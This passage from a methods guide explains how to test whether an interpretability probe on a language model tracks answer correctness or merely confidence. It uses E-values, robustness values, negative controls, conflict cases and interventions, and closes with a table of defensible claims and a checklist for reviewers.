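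For a correctness probe, the E-value can depend on whether the researcher counts right answers or wrong ones. If 90% of high-scoring answers and 80% of low-scoring ones are right, the risk ratio for being right is 1.125 and the E-value is 1.5. The risk ratio for being wrong is 2 and the E-value is 3.4. When the outcome is common, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio in place of the risk ratio, which gives an E-value of about 2.4 for both counts.

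In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object that the E-value adds nothing to the effect estimate, since the E-value is almost a linear function of that estimate. They also worry that automatic calculation gives researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. The first objection is correct but not very damaging, because the E-value is only meant to put the estimate on a scale that readers can compare with known confounders.

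Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values, of which only 14 reported that confounding probably threatened a main conclusion. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, note that only 34 of the 87 named a specific confounder. But 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend naming the likely confounders, comparing the E-value with the associations of measured variables, and reporting a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

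### The robustness value

Probing studies usually report correlations, which suit a measure from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. Let $r$ be the partial correlation between the probe score and the label after the adjustment for confidence. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining variance in the probe score that the leftover confounder explains. Let $b$ be the corresponding share for the label, after also removing what the probe score explains. The confounder can bring the association to zero if

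$$\frac{a\,b}{1-a} \ge f^2, \qquad f^2 = \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

The robustness value is the point at which the two shares are equal:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right)$$

Carmichael's partial correlation of 0.289 for GPT-2 gives $f^2 = 0.091$ and a robustness value of 0.26. This means a leftover confounder would have to explain 26% of the remaining variance in both the probe score and the label to reduce the partial correlation to zero. When the controls include entropy, the partial correlation is 0.211 and the robustness value is 0.19.

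The weaker a confounder's link to one variable, the stronger its link to the other must be to account for the result. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) also stresses this trade-off. In the first GPT-2 result, a confounder that explained only 10% of the remaining variance in the probe score would have to explain 82% of the remaining variance in the label. A confounder that explained all of the label's remaining variance would still have to explain 8.4% of the probe score's, which equals $r^2$.

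These figures are approximate because Cinelli and Hazlett derived the formula for linear regression and Carmichael's correlations use ranks. The 26% is a share of the variance in ranks, which may differ from the share of variance in the loss itself.

The "leftover confounder" can combine question difficulty, noise in the measure of confidence, and any nonlinear relationship that the adjustment missed. The critical reliability described earlier covers only random error in one measure.

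The share $b$ is hard to interpret because few people have an intuition about the label's variance after removing the probe score. Suppose both shares instead refer to the variance left after the controls alone. The leftover confounder then removes the association when the product of its correlations with the probe score and the label equals $r$. If the two correlations are equal, the confounder must explain a share $r$ of each variable's remaining variance, or 28.9% for the first GPT-2 result. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound with a similar product form that doesn't require a linear model, and its share for one variable doesn't involve the other.

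The simpler version also gives the right answer in the running example. Five bins leave a correlation of 0.155, so a confounder would have to explain 15.5% of the remaining variance in each variable to account for it. The differences in confidence within the bins explain exactly that much.

More data narrows the uncertainty but doesn't raise the robustness value. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore define a second value, the confounding strength at which the result would lose statistical significance. For a partial correlation of 0.2 and 2,000 items, the robustness value is 18% and the second value is 15%.

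### Is a confounder that strong plausible?

Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for the robustness value. They write that a value of 15% would hardly be good news in a study with poor controls but might be in a well-designed one. They suggest comparing the leftover confounder with a variable that the researchers measured.

For GPT-2, entropy is a natural comparison for the strength of a leftover confounder. If entropy was related equally strongly to the probe score and the loss, the drop in correlation from 0.289 to 0.211 after controlling for it means that it explained about 10% of the remaining variance in each. A second confounder of the same strength, unrelated to entropy, would lower the correlation to about 0.11, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Two such confounders would remove the correlation.

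By the 0.15 limit, one more confounder as strong as entropy would eliminate the GPT-2 result, although a much weaker one could not. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence of a signal beyond confidence.

The comparison also requires a strong comparison variable. Adding the length of the activation vector to GPT-2's controls changed nothing, so a leftover confounder "ten times as strong as vector length" could still be very weak. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak comparison variables make a result look more robust than it is.

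Reading a variable's strength off the fitted regression can give a misleading benchmark, even if the variable is well chosen. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong confounders, only one of which the researcher had measured. The regression gave a spurious effect of 0.5. When they assumed that the hidden confounder was as strong as the measured one appeared to be, the estimate fell to 0.31 instead of zero. Both confounders affected the treatment, making it a collider, so controlling for it distorted the measured confounder's association with the outcome. Their software, sensemakr, calculates a bound that corrects for this.

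The corrected bound still assumes that the hidden confounder is unrelated to the measured ones, which is doubtful for confidence because its measures overlap. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) offers a method that allows the hidden and measured confounders to be correlated. No method can show that the hidden confounder resembles the measured ones, and *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that there is no inherent reason to assume it does. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that "relative importance" can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different check, so the researcher should choose a definition before seeing the results.

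### One study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a probe tracks correctness and not confidence on short factual questions. The probe reads the last token of the answer, and the main test uses 2,000 questions held out from training. The thresholds below suit this example, and other studies would need their own.

1. **Write the claim.** The researcher records the reading, the measures of confidence, the causal assumptions and the smallest signal worth claiming, here a partial correlation of 0.1. If the researcher can't describe answers for which correctness and confidence predict different scores, the study should stop at the predictive claim. No result counts against the claim yet, but the researcher lists the ones that will.

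2. **Pilot the measures of confidence.** On 300 other questions, the researcher collects entropy, agreement across samples and ten ratings of stated confidence under different wordings. Ten ratings with a reliability of 0.63 and unrelated errors give an average with a reliability of 0.94, which would keep the spurious partial correlation just below 0.1. If the pilot falls short of this, adjustment can support only the predictive claim, and the stronger claim has to rest on steps 5 and 6. The pilot doesn't use the probe, so it can show that the study is impractical but not that the claim is false.

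3. **Adjust for confidence.** The researcher computes residuals on held-out folds, corrects for the estimated reliability, and repeats the analysis without stated confidence, which may be an effect of correctness. If the probe doesn't improve predictions from measured confidence, the study ends. A corrected partial correlation below 0.1 counts against the semantic claim, even if the uncorrected one is significant.

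4. **Run negative controls.** One control uses labels simulated from a different measure of confidence than the one in the adjustment. Another uses the correctness of a second answer to the same question. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how closely a control's confounding must match the original in size and direction. If a simulated label is unrelated to the probe score even before adjustment, the researcher must replace it. A real result no larger than the simulated ones counts against the claim, and so does a probe that predicts the second answer's correctness as well as the first's.

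5. **Test conflict cases.** The researcher builds a separate set for each measure of confidence, with at least 260 cases split evenly, enough to detect an AUROC of 0.60. If sampling can't produce that many, the study can't support the semantic claim. An AUROC below 0.5 on any set counts against that claim, though the predictive claim may still hold.

6. **Intervene.** The researcher steers confidence while the model processes a fixed answer, then reads the probe at a later token with steering off. If stated confidence doesn't move, or unrelated abilities deteriorate, the test is uninformative and the researcher should stop and repair it. Suppose stated confidence rises by one standard deviation. A probe that reads only confidence should rise by about 0.8, so a rise of more than 0.2 beyond that from control vectors counts against the claim. So does a score that stays the same when a change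 of question makes the same answer right.

7. **Calculate the sensitivity.** The researcher reports the robustness value for the adjusted result and for its loss of significance, next to the strength of the best measure of confidence. If a known confounder could plausibly be strong enough, the researcher should measure it and return to step 3 instead of arguing about it. A result that one more confounder as strong as entropy would remove counts against any claim about confidence in general.

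The order saves work because the steps that require less effort come first and can end the study before the more demanding ones. It also keeps the researcher from treating the robustness value as a substitute for conflict cases or interventions.

### What the results allow an author to write

Each sentence in the table assumes that the researcher tested new questions and names the model and the kind of question.

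| Pattern of results | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts correctness inside wide confidence bins, with no further tests | "The probe score predicts correctness within these bins of token probability." |
| The probe improves predictions from a flexible model of token probability | "The probe score improves the prediction of correctness when token probability is already known." |
| The same, but correcting for measurement error removes the signal | "The probe score adds to token probability, but a better measure of confidence could explain the improvement." |
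| The probe predicts a second answer's correctness as well as the first's | "The probe score predicts which questions the model tends to answer correctly." |
| The signal remains after correction and negative controls, but the AUROC on conflict cases is below 0.5 | "The probe score follows confidence more than correctness, but it also carries information that the measured confidence does not explain." |
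| The AUROC is above 0.5 on the conflict cases for every measure | "The probe ranks right answers above wrong ones even when these measures of confidence favour the wrong ones." |
| The same, and the score responds to a change in correctness but not to a change in confidence | "On these questions, the probe score tracks correctness and not confidence, as measured and manipulated here." |
| The same, and changing the probed activations changes whether the model revises its answer, while its confidence stays the same | "The model uses the probed information to decide whether to revise, by a route other than the confidence measured here." |

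### When a paper reports only a within-bin figure

A reviewer can often estimate how much the bins might have left behind. Suppose confidence is the only link between the probe score and the label, and let $r$ be their correlation across all the answers. If a share $v$ of the variance of confidence remains inside the bins, the spurious correlation there is at least

$$\frac{r\,v}{1-r+r\,v}$$

A paper might report an AUROC of 0.68 overall and 0.57 within five equal-sized bins of confidence. If half the answers are right and the variables follow a bell curve, these correspond to correlations of about 0.40 and 0.15. With a perfect measure of confidence, $v$ is 0.10 and the formula gives 0.06, so the width of the bins need not explain the result. With a reliability of 0.63, $v$ is 0.435 and the formula gives 0.22, which is more than the 0.15 the paper found. Confidence could explain the whole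 result at any reliability up to about 0.82.

The reviewer can then ask the authors for the following:

- the number of bins, their edges and the share of answers in each, especially the top one
- the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers inside each bin
- the same result with 10 and 20 bins, and with a spline in place of bins
- the reliability of the confidence measure, or the result with a second measure of a different kind
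- the probe's AUROC on confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones
- the number of answers that the researchers dropped, and why, since Fox, Adrien and colleagues, in *It's not all about residual confounding*, point out that selection bias and missing data can matter as much as confounding
- the robustness value, with a named confounder to compare it with

If the authors can't supply any of these, the reviewer can ask them to use the first sentence in the table.
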